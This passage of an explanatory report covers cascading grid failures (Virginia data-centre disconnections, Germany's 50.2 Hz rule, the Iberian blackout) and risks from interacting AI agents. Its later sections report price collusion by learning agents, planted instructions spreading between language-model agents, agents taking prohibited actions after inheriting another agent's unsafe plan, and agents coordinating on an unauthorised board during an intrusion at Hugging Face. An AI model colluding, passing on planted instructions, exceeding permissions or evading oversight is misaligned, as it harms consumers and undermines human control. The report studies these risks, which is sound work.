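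PJM suddenly had too much generation. Its exports to neighbouring grids rose from 2,119 to 5,304 MW within 30 seconds, and the frequency reached 60.092 hertz. PJM's operators ordered generators to reduce output and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, less than the 30 the rules allow. Some capacitor banks disconnected automatically to lower the voltage, and operators made further corrections. The data centres returned within half an hour. McLaughlin (2026), in *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid*, reported flickering lights in northern Virginia and voltage disturbances as far away as Chicago.

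The preliminary figures differ slightly. Dominion's two waves add up to 4,069 MW, but its total load fell by 3,869 MW and PJM's by 3,779 MW. PJM's chart also shows the load at its lowest point by 07:56:45, almost a minute before the second wave in Dominion's log. If the two waves were only seconds apart, it is harder to tell whether the second was a reaction to high voltage or a late reaction to the original dips.

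Operators restored the grid in time, so this was not a loss of controllability. But neither company had any warning or could stop the data centres from switching over, so operators could correct only the consequences. In September, PJM (2026) reported that David Souder, who directs its system operations, had called this type of operation "unsustainable".

### Voltage thresholds and disturbance counters

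Investigators know more about an earlier event in the same area, on the evening of 10 July 2024, when a lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV line. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's grids, described it in *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (January 2025). The failure and the attempts to reconnect the line caused six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds and cut the local voltage to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal. About 1,500 MW of demand, all from data centres, left the grid. Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Event*, counted about 60 separate data-centre loads at 25 to 30 substations, which dropped by 2 to 85 MW each.

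These sites acted alike partly because they used similar voltage thresholds. Data-centre companies told NERC that their designs follow the ITIC curve, an industry guideline for how long computer equipment should tolerate an abnormal voltage. The curve allows for a complete loss of voltage for 20 milliseconds, or a fall to 70 per cent of normal for half a second. The 2024 dips lasted longer than 20 milliseconds and took the voltage below 70 per cent of normal, so backup supplies had to take over.

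How long a site stays off the grid depends on its backup system. A battery system normally returns the load to the grid soon after the voltage recovers. A rotary system, which uses a flywheel and a diesel engine, usually runs until staff switch the load back. Some sites add a disturbance counter to a central battery system or to small batteries in each rack. If the counter reaches a set number within a set time, typically three in one minute, the site moves to backup power and stays there until staff reconnect it.

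The counters explain most of the 2024 loss. About 1,260 MW disconnected at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and stayed disconnected for hours. A counter is a reasonable precaution for a single site, since repeated dips may mean that a longer outage is coming. Reconnecting a line automatically is also reasonable, because it restores service quickly after a temporary fault. But the line's routine retries caused three dips within a minute, which triggered the counters. NERC advises grid operators to consider this interaction when they set the timing of retries, although longer gaps would also delay the return of a healthy line.

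Dominion's log for 2026 shows similar timing, with a retry 16 seconds after the first fault and the main loss of load eight seconds after that. This would fit counters set to three, but the preliminary findings do not mention counters and list only poor voltage ride-through (failure to stay connected during a brief disturbance) as the likely cause.

| | 10 July 2024 | 22 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
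| Initial failure | Lightning arrester on a 230 kV line | Conductor on a 230 kV line |
| Demand that left | About 1,500 MW | About 3,800 to 3,900 MW |
| Highest frequency | 60.047 Hz | 60.092 Hz |
| Return to the grid | Hours later for most of the load | Within 30 minutes |
| Role of counters | Caused most of the lasting loss | Not established |

Before these events, data-centre owners could look up their own settings and equipment makers knew the defaults they had supplied, but grid operators generally knew neither. According to Bauer, NERC learned about the counters in a call with the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, after the 2024 event. Operators could measure voltage and load at every substation, but those measurements would not reveal a counter that had never reached three. Data-centre owners also could not tell how many of their neighbours used the same setting.

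Two years after the first event, this information was still incomplete. Idaho National Laboratory's *Digital Assurance for Large Load Growth* (2026) describes operators as lacking assured visibility and control of large loads. As in most recorded grid failures, simple voltage monitors and switches triggered the disconnection in Virginia. Some of the servers there may have run AI, but AI played no part in disconnecting them.

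### Ride-through rules

NERC's first response was to ask grid companies for better information. An earlier alert had revealed that many of them had no process for coordinating protection settings with large customers, according to a NERC presentation (2026). On 4 May 2026 NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) lists seven actions. Among other things, planners should obtain each data centre's protection settings and work out which faults would make many sites disconnect. Grid owners should test new sites, if possible with the voltage 10 per cent above and below normal, and install instruments that record how sites behave during faults.

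The alert went to grid companies because data centres were not registered with NERC and its standards did not apply to them. Recipients had to reply by 3 August but did not have to carry out the actions. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) confusingly described the actions as ones that companies "must implement".

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates American transmission, has more power to compel a change. On 18 June 2026, FERC (2026) ordered PJM to show that its tariff, the document that sets its terms of service, deals adequately with large loads. FERC's questions included whether PJM needs ride-through requirements and whether it needs limits on how fast large loads change their demand or return after a disturbance (Egan and Choi, 2026). On 16 July, six days before the event in Virginia, FERC also ordered NERC to submit its first enforceable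 standards for data centres by the end of the year.

On 8 September PJM presented a draft ride-through rule, *Minimum Voltage Ride-Through Requirements for Large Computational Loads* (2026). The draft would have required sites that use at least 50 MW and connect at 100 kV or more to stay connected during faults that the grid clears normally. On 16 November PJM (2026) filed its proposal with FERC and asked for it to take effect on 16 January 2027. New sites would have to comply before they could connect and operate. Existing sites would have a year from the effective date, or from the start of commercial operation if later. PJM says the rule would have reduced the effects of the July event had data centres followed it. Limits on how fast sites can reconnect are still to come. PJM has also proposed studying requests from large customers and generators together in a one-year review (Howland,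 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

NERC's standards are proceeding separately and passed their final ballot in October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) describes the proposals that NERC and PJM each sent to FERC in November.

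| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| NERC's Level 3 alert | The deadline for replies has passed, and the actions remain voluntary |
| FERC's order of 18 June | PJM has responded with proposed changes to its tariff |
| PJM's ride-through rule | Before FERC, with a proposed start on 16 January 2027 |
| NERC's first standards | Before FERC since November; they cover data and connection requirements, but no minimum ride-through |
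| NERC's ride-through standard | Expected in 2027 |

Data-centre owners object that staying connected through voltage disturbances puts their equipment at risk. They told NERC that their protection exists to prevent outages and that cooling is critical after a disturbance. A site that stays connected through a deep voltage dip may lose its cooling and then its servers, while the whole grid benefits. Owners of existing sites also face the cost of changing equipment that met the rules when they installed it. In its alert, NERC partly accepts this argument by asking for better ride-through only up to the limits of the equipment. PJM's Emanuel Bernabeu argues that the data centres are "too sensitive" and disconnect too early.

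The two sides may disagree less than this suggests. Servers can run on batteries for a fraction of a second without much harm to the grid, provided the site draws grid power again once the voltage recovers. Many battery systems already do this. The longer disconnections in 2024 came from counters and rotary systems, and changing a counter is much easier than building servers that can tolerate a 75 per cent fall in voltage. Coordinating the sites' return also matters, because thousands of megawatts of demand reconnecting at once would cause a sudden shortage of power.

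### Germany's 50.2 Hz problem

Solar and wind farms caused a similar problem on the supply side. Their inverters, which convert their power to match the grid's alternating current, often came set to disconnect during minor disturbances. In 2019, PJM adopted voluntary guidelines for inverters to stay connected during disturbances, which is called ride-through. Before that, Germany had to change equipment at hundreds of thousands of sites.

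From the mid-2000s, German technical rules required small solar installations to disconnect when the frequency rose above 50.2 hertz. Disconnection helps to lower a high frequency and prevents an installation from feeding power into a local line that engineers believe is dead. The rule did no harm while solar power was scarce. By 2011, however, Germany had more than 20,000 MW of solar capacity, much of it set to disconnect at the same threshold, while continental Europe kept a reserve of 3,000 MW for a sudden loss of generation.

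Suppose that inverters supplying 10,000 MW of solar power are all set to disconnect at 50.2 hertz, and that a fault elsewhere leaves the grid with a surplus of 2,000 MW. When the frequency passes that threshold, the inverters all disconnect, the surplus becomes a shortage of 8,000 MW, and the frequency falls steeply. Under the rule for new installations from 2012, each inverter instead reduces its output by 40 per cent per hertz above 50.2. At 50.7 hertz, solar output has fallen by a fifth, which removes the surplus even if no other generator responds.

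Frequencies that high are rare but possible. On 4 November 2006 the European grid split into three parts, and the frequency in the north-eastern part briefly exceeded 51 hertz. The split happened at night, when no solar panels were producing power.

Germany's System Stability Ordinance of 2012 ordered the retrofit of more than 300,000 existing installations larger than 10 kW. Technicians changed the settings or updated the inverters so that output would fall gradually, or so that different inverters would disconnect at different frequencies. Electricity customers paid for this through network charges and the renewable energy levy, whereas a different number in the original rule would have cost almost nothing. Souder similarly argues that requirements for data centres should be in place before they connect.

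### Three parallel lines

The German inverters would have disconnected together because they shared a threshold. In a *cascading failure*, each failure shifts stress to other components and makes them fail, so a component can fail without reacting to the original fault.

Three identical lines run side by side between a power station and a city. Each carries 60 units of power and has a limit of 80. If one line trips, the other two must carry 90 each. Both are above their limit, so their relays disconnect them too. In practice one will act slightly before the other:

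| Lines in service | Load on each | Cut in demand needed to stop the cascade |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 20 |
| 1 | 180 | 100 |
| 0 | none | Too late: the city has lost all 180 |

Before the first failure, the lines carry 180 of their combined capacity of 240. But the city can survive the loss of a line only if its demand is at most 160, because the two remaining lines can carry 80 each. What grid operators call the *N−1 criterion* requires the network to remain within its limits after the loss of any single component. Here, that means leaving a third of the lines' capacity unused in normal operation. Larger groups of lines need a smaller share of spare capacity, such as a tenth for ten lines.

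The table also shows how controllability can disappear during a cascade. After the first failure, an operator can keep 160 units of demand supplied by cutting the other 20, but once a second line trips, the same cut no longer helps. Removing the relays would not help either, because the overloaded lines would heat up until they sagged or broke.

Overheating takes time, so operators sometimes have several minutes to act. The official inquiry into Italy's blackout of 28 September 2003 reports that a Swiss line carrying power towards Italy failed at 03:01 after an electric arc to a tree. Italy reduced its imports by about 300 MW over the next 20 minutes, but that was too little, and a second line overloaded and failed at 03:25. The remaining lines into Italy then tripped within seconds.

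### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The blackout of mainland Spain and Portugal was a cascade of a different kind, driven by high voltage instead of overloaded lines. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up an expert panel that published its final report in 2026. Its reconstruction, in local Spanish time, is as follows:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:07 and 12:19–12:22 | Power flows, voltage and frequency oscillate |
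| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | About 200 MW of smaller wind and solar generation disconnects |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, removing 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | About 730 MW of solar generation near Badajoz disconnects |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | More wind and solar plants trip, taking the total loss above 2,000 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
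| 12:33:19–12:33:22 | Automatic equipment disconnects customers to support the frequency |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The Spanish and Portuguese systems collapse |

The collapse came 27 seconds after the failure near Granada. During the earlier oscillations, operators had reduced exports to France and connected more lines within Spain. These steps damped the oscillations but also raised the voltage, because lightly loaded lines behave like capacitors.

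Generators can hold the voltage down by absorbing *reactive power*, which flows back and forth between the grid and electric or magnetic fields without doing useful work. Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage, so a plant that produced less also absorbed less. When a plant disconnected because of high voltage, it stopped absorbing reactive power and left the lines carrying less power. Both effects raised the voltage for the plants that remained connected.

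The automatic defences could not break this loop. Europe's emergency schemes disconnect customers to counter a fall in frequency, but disconnecting them also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage further.

ENTSO-E's panel attributed the blackout to many interacting factors, including the oscillations, gaps in voltage control, and the rapid disconnection of generators. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to run at up to 435 kV, compared with the usual 420 kV elsewhere in continental Europe, which left a smaller margin before protective equipment acted. Some plants also disconnected before the voltage reached the level at which the rules allowed them to. The panel did not assign legal responsibility.

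The companies involved still dispute who was most at fault. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, blamed conventional power stations for absorbing less reactive power than the rules required, and other generators for disconnecting too early. The large electricity companies replied that their plants had complied and that Red Eléctrica had scheduled too few conventional stations to control the voltage that day. The Spanish government's inquiry in June 2025 found fault on both sides, concluding that the system had too little voltage control and that some of the stations paid to provide it did not respond adequately.

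In a broader argument about renewable energy, critics pointed out that solar panels lack the heavy spinning machines that slow a fall in frequency. Red Eléctrica answered that more spinning mass would not have prevented the collapse. The sequence of events supports that answer, since the voltage was already rising and generators were disconnecting before the frequency fell far. Renewable plants still contributed to the collapse because of how the rules required them to operate. Spain's regulator changed those rules in June 2025 so that wind and solar plants could help control voltage.

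### Interdependent networks

A cascade can also pass between networks of different kinds. Power stations need communications for remote control, and communications equipment needs electricity. Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues modelled such pairs in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2010), using the Italian blackout as their main illustration. In their simplest model, each node in network A depends on one node in network B, and the reverse. The cascade runs as follows:

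1. A random share of the nodes in A fails.
2. Any surviving node in A that has lost its connection to the network's largest connected group also fails.
3. Every node in B whose partner has failed stops working, and so does any node in B that is cut off from B's largest group.
4. These failures pass back to A in the same way, and the process repeats until no more nodes fail.

For large random networks, a short equation gives the final result. Let p be the share of nodes in A that survive the initial failure, k the average number of links per node within each network, and x the share of nodes still working at the end. Then

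x = p(1 − e^(−kx))²

The expression in brackets is the chance that a node has at least one link to the working group in its own network. It is squared because a node and its partner must both have such a link. For a single network, the same equation applies without the square.

Suppose k is 4. In a single network, the largest group shrinks gradually as nodes fail, and disappears only when 75 per cent of them have failed. The paired networks collapse after an initial failure of about 39 per cent. Just before that point, 31 per cent of the nodes still work, but a slightly larger initial failure leaves none working. An operator who watches the share of working nodes would therefore get little warning. Buldyrev and colleagues also found that networks with a few very well-connected nodes, which withstand random failures well on their own, become more fragile when paired.

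Whether the collapse is abrupt depends on how many nodes rely on the other network. In a follow-up paper, also from 2010, Roni Parshani, Buldyrev and Shlomo Havlin modelled networks in which some nodes work independently, like a communications mast with its own generator. When enough nodes are independent, the networks decline gradually instead of collapsing suddenly.

Power engineers object that these models leave out how electricity flows. In the example of the three parallel lines, two lines still connect the power station to the city after one fails, so a model based only on connections would predict no further damage, when in fact both remaining lines overload and trip. The model can also exaggerate damage, because it counts a town as failed once the town is cut off from the largest group, even if a local generator could supply it. The Italian blackout itself began with overloaded lines,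 which the model does not represent.

In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* (2010), Paul Hines and colleagues compared measures based on network connections with simulations that calculated power flows. They found that the connection measures could be misleading about which failures would cause large blackouts. In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (2017), Mert Korkali and colleagues simulated power flows in a grid linked to a communications network that helped control it during a cascade. In all but the most extreme version of the model, closer links between the two networks made the grid less vulnerable, because controllers could reduce demand or generation before more lines tripped. Closer links were harmful only when failures could pass too easily between the networks.

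## Learning agents that adapt to one another

A learning program changes its own responses as it gains experience, whereas a relay set to disconnect at 50.2 hertz keeps that setting until a technician changes it. An operator who measured last month how a learning program reacts to a price therefore cannot rely on the same reaction today. When several learning programs share a network, each one's environment includes the others, so a policy that once worked may fail after the other programs change their behavior.

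### Two programs that keep overtaking each other

Suppose a pricing program can put a surcharge on electricity at either 1 a.m. or 3 a.m. It earns more if a fleet of electric vans charges during the surcharge. The fleet's own program looks for the hour without one. After the first night, each program chooses whatever would have worked best against the other's choice the night before:

| Night | Surcharge at | Vans charge at | Fleet pays the surcharge |
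|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 a.m. | 1 a.m. | Yes |
| 2 | 1 a.m. | 3 a.m. | No |
| 3 | 3 a.m. | 3 a.m. | Yes |
| 4 | 3 a.m. | 1 a.m. | No |
| 5 | 1 a.m. | 1 a.m. | Yes |

The cycle repeats every four nights, and the fleet pays the surcharge every second night. The fleet's program would still get a perfect score every time if it were tested against the previous night's surcharge.

Learning in smaller steps does not cure this. Let p be the probability that the vans charge at 1 a.m. and q the probability that the surcharge applies then, and write x = p − ½ and y = q − ½. When x and y are both zero, neither program can gain by changing its own choice alone, a situation that economists call a *Nash equilibrium*. Now let each program shift its probability slightly in the direction that does better against the other's current probability:

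new x = x − hy

new y = y + hx

Here h is the speed of learning. Squaring both equations and adding them shows that the squared distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of 1 + h² every night. If h is 0.2, the distance itself grows by 2 per cent a night. A pair that starts 0.1 away from the equilibrium takes 80 to 90 nights to reach the point where one program always picks the same hour. Halving h slows the growth about fourfold but does not reverse it. If either program stopped learning, the other would soon find its best reply and keep it.

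*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from *Q-learning*, a method in which a program keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings. A single Q-learning agent finds the best policy under mild assumptions, but several learning together can cycle without settling. In the hourly price loop, a supplier could damp the swings by measuring how strongly customers respond, but that measurement goes out of date if the customers are learning and their responses change.

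A learned policy can also fail when the market around it changes for other reasons. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026) simulates households that trade solar power with one another. One of its bidding programs usually repeats the price that has earned most so far and occasionally tries another at random. When the researchers raised the prices for trading with the utility by 7 cents, this program did worse than random bidding because it kept to its old prices. A language model, GPT-5-mini, did about as well as before. The comparison favours the language model, whose instructions included the new utility prices, and the random bidder, which switched to the new price range at once. The researchers changed the prices only once, whereas other learning agents would keep changing the market.

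### The Fraunhofer smart-grid scenario

In December 2025 the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS published a scenario for a power grid in which AI agents interact at every level. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, place the agents on four layers:

- In the home, separate agents run the heating, appliances, solar panels and battery, and a home energy manager coordinates them.
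- A *virtual power plant* pools many homes, and its aggregator agent bids for them in the wholesale market.
- On the national grid, agents forecast supply and demand, relieve overloaded lines, allocate reserves and look for cyberattacks, in support of human operators.
- Between countries, agents trade electricity and help to coordinate frequency and power flows.

A control centre collects measurements from across the grid and sends out commands. The four layers follow earlier research on smart grids, but the scenario assumes the agents on the upper two. It describes four patterns that could emerge from their interaction:

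| Pattern | Trigger | What an operator would see | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herding | A forecast or news item that many trading agents treat as a signal to buy | Prices that climb away from costs and demand, then suddenly fall | Scenario, plus observed herding in energy markets that does not single out AI |
| Tacit collusion | One agent raises its price and a rival follows | Rivals' prices rising together without a rise in costs | Scenario, plus a simulation of car-charging companies |
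| Chaotic market | Agents that follow trends, oppose them or fake them trade together | Price bubbles of varying size that nobody can forecast | Scenario, plus theory and simulations |
| Emergent communication | Agents with partial information learn signals of their own | Messages nobody can interpret, then a sudden loss of coordination | Scenario, plus simulations of the signalling but not of the full collapse |

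Herding reinforces itself. Programs that analyse news buy electricity, which raises the price slightly. Programs that follow trends then buy more, and the trade press reports the rise, which produces fresh signals to buy. The scenario starts this loop with an optimistic forecast of renewable output, which would normally lower the price. A forecast of shortage would fit better. Darius and colleagues cite research by Chang and colleagues, which found that participants in real energy markets increasingly followed one another during oil-price swings and crises such as the COVID-19 pandemic. The fastest well-known case is the crash of 6 May 2010, when the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. According to Hammond and colleagues, later studies concluded that high-speed trading programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it.

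The chaotic pattern requires a mixture of agents. Trend-followers push a price up, and contrarians normally steady the market by selling when the price looks too high. Manipulative agents make small purchases to imitate the start of a trend, then sell to the trend-followers at the higher price. Mathematicians have found chaos in many models of learning agents, and in some of these models it becomes more common as the number of agents grows. But as of February 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no case involving the most advanced AI systems.

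The emergent communication pattern has the most steps. Agents learn an efficient code that people cannot read, an attacker learns to imitate it, false messages disrupt the agents' coordination, and the failure spreads through the grid. The evidence for the first step mostly shows benefits. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, agents that learned when to communicate sent up to 30 to 40 per cent fewer messages, while voltage stayed at least as stable. The examples given for the last step are the Italian blackout of 2003 and a 2015 cyberattack in Ukraine that cut power to about 225,000 households. Like most recorded grid failures, neither involved AI, so they are not evidence about learning agents. The scenario is useful as a list of things to monitor, but it gives no basis for estimating how likely such a collapse is.

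### Higher prices without an agreement

Tacit collusion has much stronger support than the other three patterns. It is possible because rivals can keep prices high without any agreement if each expects to lose more than it gains by undercutting the other. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a day while both charge a high price. A seller who undercuts the other earns 15 that day, but then the rival lowers its price for good and both earn 8. Let δ be the value of tomorrow's profit relative to today's. Keeping the price high pays if

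10/(1 − δ) ≥ 15 + 8δ/(1 − δ)

which holds when δ is at least 5/7, or about 0.71. A program can learn such behaviour by trial and error without any instruction to collude. This weakens an operator's control, too, if prices are the operator's main way to steer supply and demand.

*AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) simulated four generating companies whose agents learned how steeply to raise their bids above cost. The agents used TD3, a form of reinforcement learning, to adjust their behaviour to earn more reward. The researchers trained them for 100,000 rounds in each of 18 versions of the market and compared the outcomes with a market in which every company bids its true cost. Prices were modestly higher than in the true-cost market when power lines had ample capacity, and much higher when line limits restricted which generators could serve which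 customers.

A high price could also mean that a generator has no competitor that can reach its customers. The researchers therefore chose three cases for further tests and forced one agent to maximise its immediate profit. In two of them, rivals punished the agent by temporarily lowering their bids, which reduced its profit, and later returned to roughly their earlier strategies. This punishment disappeared when agents could no longer remember past rounds or give much weight to future profit, but bids did not consistently fall, so the line limits alone explained part of the high prices. In the third case, rivals did not punish the agent.

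Two of the three cases were consistent with tacit collusion, but the researchers chose the cases they considered most informative, so this is not an estimate of how often collusion occurs. The agents did not communicate when they bid, but the training method could use information from the whole market, which rival companies would not normally share.

The language models in Lotfi and colleagues' market also raised prices. When GPT-5-mini bid for all ten buyers and ten sellers, the price rose from about 14 to 18 cents per kilowatt-hour over 100 rounds and was still rising at the end. The Nash equilibrium was 15 cents, and programs that learned by trial and error settled at about 16.5 cents. Buyers could instead buy from the utility at 20 cents and sellers could sell to it at 10, so each side gained 5 cents from trading locally at 15 cents, while at 18 cents sellers gained 8 and buyers gained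 2. Lotfi and colleagues explain that the sellers inferred from past prices that buyers would accept anything below 20 cents. They did not test whether sellers would punish a rival for undercutting, so the rise may not be collusion.

#### Evidence from real markets

Australian electricity data suggest that shared software can also weaken competition. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) examines large batteries whose owners use commercial programs to bid every five minutes. Eschenbaum estimated the value of each battery's stored energy, then recalculated market outcomes with slightly different bids. In the evening peak, batteries passed up profitable sales that would have lowered the profits of other owners' batteries running the same software. The effect appeared only where one software provider handled more than about 30 per cent of the battery capacity bidding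 close to the market price. It cost consumers an estimated $5.5 million a year.

To check the result, Eschenbaum compared the real groups of batteries with 500 artificial groups that used different software. None of the artificial groups explained the bids as well as the real ones. Eschenbaum inferred the behaviour from bids and did not examine the programs' code, so the study cannot show whether the programs learned to protect one another's profits or do so because of their design. Either way, a regulator who looked only at who owns the batteries would miss the behaviour.

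Under new rules, Australia's electricity market began publishing in July 2025 how much energy the batteries in each region held. The change improved the timing of batteries' sales, but it also made bids from batteries with the same software more alike.

In an earlier example, many German petrol stations adopted pricing programs from 2017 onward. This raised profit margins by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors and by 9 per cent across all markets with competition, according to research that Hammond and colleagues cite.

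#### The case that collusion is fragile

Critics reply that experiments often use nearly identical agents in very simple markets. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, asked how well collusion survives when the sellers differ. Their sellers were language models based on DeepSeek-R1, and a patient seller was one whose instructions told it to maximise profit over a long period:

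| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One patient, one Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient sellers | 36% |
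| Four patient sellers | 11% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |

The inequality above helps explain the second row. With δ at 0.5, undercutting is worth 23 and keeping the price high is worth only 20, so a short-sighted seller cuts its price. Missing data has a similar effect, because a seller cannot punish a rival's price cut without observing it. A difference in model size did not help customers, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. Adding a third seller did not help them either, but with five sellers the price was almost competitive.

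Whether pricing programs learn to collude also depends on the algorithm. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reviews experiments in which collusion depended on details of Q-learning, or broke down when researchers moved trained programs into a different market. It also finds little evidence that companies widely use Q-learning to set prices. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) tests newer methods, which reached cooperative prices in some runs. It leaves open whether real pricing programs learn by similar trial and error.

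Market rules can make collusion easier or harder. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), five buyers and five sellers, all language models, traded for 30 rounds. The sellers colluded more when they could talk to one another and less under regulatory oversight. Pressure to make more profit led them to collude sooner and more strongly. Mixing different models did not reliably reduce collusion. The Australian evidence comes from real markets, but it concerns companies that share a program, so we can learn little from it about rivals whose programs learn separately.

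### How errors and instructions spread between language models

Networks of language-model agents can change their behaviour without retraining, because one agent's output becomes another's input. An agent that receives a false statement may repeat it or base its own work on it, and the next agent then has two apparent sources for the same error.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model this like an epidemic. Let β be the chance per round that an agent holding the error passes it to a particular recipient, and δ now the chance that an agent drops it. If each agent receives messages from m others, an error that few agents hold spreads at first when

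βm > δ

For networks with an uneven pattern of links, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of links replaces m. Xie and colleagues planted a single false claim in groups of agents and fitted the model to its spread:

| Links between agents | β | δ | Agents with the error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through a central hub | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| In successive layers | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| In layers, with links inside each layer | 0.85 | 0.02 | 82% |
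| Decentralised | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The low values of δ are the most worrying result, since agents rarely dropped the error once they had accepted it. With the decentralised values and three incoming links per agent, the share of agents holding the error roughly doubles each round at first, since 1 − 0.025 + 3 × 0.37 is about 2.1. The condition never holds in a chain without loops, because the eigenvalue is zero, even though an error can still travel from the first agent to the last. Xie and colleagues added software that traces claims back through earlier messages and intervenes when an error spreads. It kept the final result free of the error in at least 89 per cent of runs.

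Errors can also build up without anyone introducing them deliberately. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. It could answer about 96 per cent of factual questions correctly at first, but fewer than 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so the exact rate is weak evidence about current models.

#### Planted instructions

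A planted instruction can spread further if it persuades each agent to pass it on. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured this in simulated populations of 30 agents that exchange files. The instruction reached 90 to 100 per cent of agents running GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 77 to 97 per cent of those running Kimi-K2.6, and 60 to 80 per cent of those running GPT-5.6 Luna. It reached about one new agent every two time steps, or every two to three with Luna. This rate was roughly steady because it depended mainly on how often agents exchanged files, so limiting file exchange would slow the spread even if the agents remained just as easy to influence.

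Other networks may allow much faster growth. Hammond and colleagues cite a simulation by Gu and colleagues of up to a million agents, in which the number of steps to reach the whole network grew only with the logarithm of its size. If the number of affected agents doubled every round, it would reach a million in 20 rounds. To sustain such growth, an instruction has to remain persuasive as it passes from agent to agent. *Mind Viruses* (2026) therefore measures the chance of infection separately at each step of a chain. In one example, the chance at the third step is about 16 per cent, so an affected agent would have to contact more than six others to affect one more on average.

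*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines why an agent that normally behaves well might join in other agents' unsafe behaviour. Wu and colleagues tested four AI systems on 20 scenarios. The systems took prohibited actions in 0 to 5 per cent of cases on ordinary tasks, but in 40 to 95 per cent when they had to continue work that already contained another agent's unsafe plan. The latter rate was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when someone asked directly for the same harmful result, so a test with direct requests would underestimate the risk. Wu and colleagues wrote the unsafe plan into each agent's history themselves and did not demonstrate unsafe behaviour spreading from one agent to the next.

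They also checked whether agents on separate tasks could reach each other. In one widely used testing tool, two supposedly separate environments shared a network by default, and a message passed between them. Disconnecting the receiving environment from the network blocked the message.

These experiments are relevant to a real incident in which OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board during an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An independent investigation by METR and Redwood, cited by Wu and colleagues, counted about 1,200 participants on the board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that took part in the attack. The incident shows that AI agents can coordinate in large numbers outside the channels their developers intended. It does not establish how the plan spread, because the agents may have found the board independently or received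 similar inputs.

### Failures that belong to the group

Hammond and colleagues argue that making each AI agent safe will not make a group of them safe. They distinguish three kinds of failure. In *miscoordination*, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In *conflict*, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, even if each faithfully serves its owner. In *collusion*, agents cooperate when people want them to compete or to check one another. Collusion also threatens safety methods that use one AI system to supervise another.

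The paper lists seven conditions that can cause these failures, including unequal information, competitive pressure, a lack of trust and security weaknesses. Two of the seven matter most for adaptive networks. *Destabilising dynamics* covers feedback loops, cycles, chaos and abrupt changes in behaviour, all of which become more likely when agents adapt to one another. *Network effects* include the spread of errors and the danger of uniformity. If many agents run on a few underlying models, they can share a weakness, just as the data centres in Virginia had similar voltage thresholds, and fail together.

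Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence available to them came from small games and simple programs, and they do not rank the risks by likelihood. Later work supports some of their claims better than others. The message-board incident involved large numbers of real agents, and the Australian batteries illustrate the danger of shared software. Keppo and colleagues' experiments partly support the recommendation to diversify agents, but the mixed groups in the double auction show its limits. Chaos among learning agents remains mainly a theoretical concern.

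Their most practical criticism is that developers build and test AI systems in isolation. Testing one agent alone cannot show how its output changes the next agent's behaviour, or how that change then affects the first agent.

### Testing linked systems over repeated use

A regulator could instead test a model of the whole loop. Nazarov, Quinn and colleagues (2025), in *humancompatible.interconnect*, offer free software for this purpose. In their basic model, an AI system broadcasts a signal such as a price, many agents respond with certain probabilities, and the system uses their combined response to choose its next signal. Virtual power plants are one of their examples. The test has four steps:

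1. Describe each part of the loop, including how likely agents are to give each possible response.
2. Run two copies of the loop from different starting states, with the same random choices in both.
3. Measure whether the gap between the copies shrinks on average, and repeat this for many pairs of states.
4. If it does, simulate the loop for a long time and compare its typical behaviour with the limits the regulator has set.

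In the paper's notation, x and x̂ are the two states, Fₘ is one possible way for the loop to move to its next state, and pₘ is the probability of that move. The loop *contracts on average* if some constant C below 1 satisfies

Σ pₘ ‖Fₘ(x) − Fₘ(x̂)‖ / ‖x − x̂‖ < C

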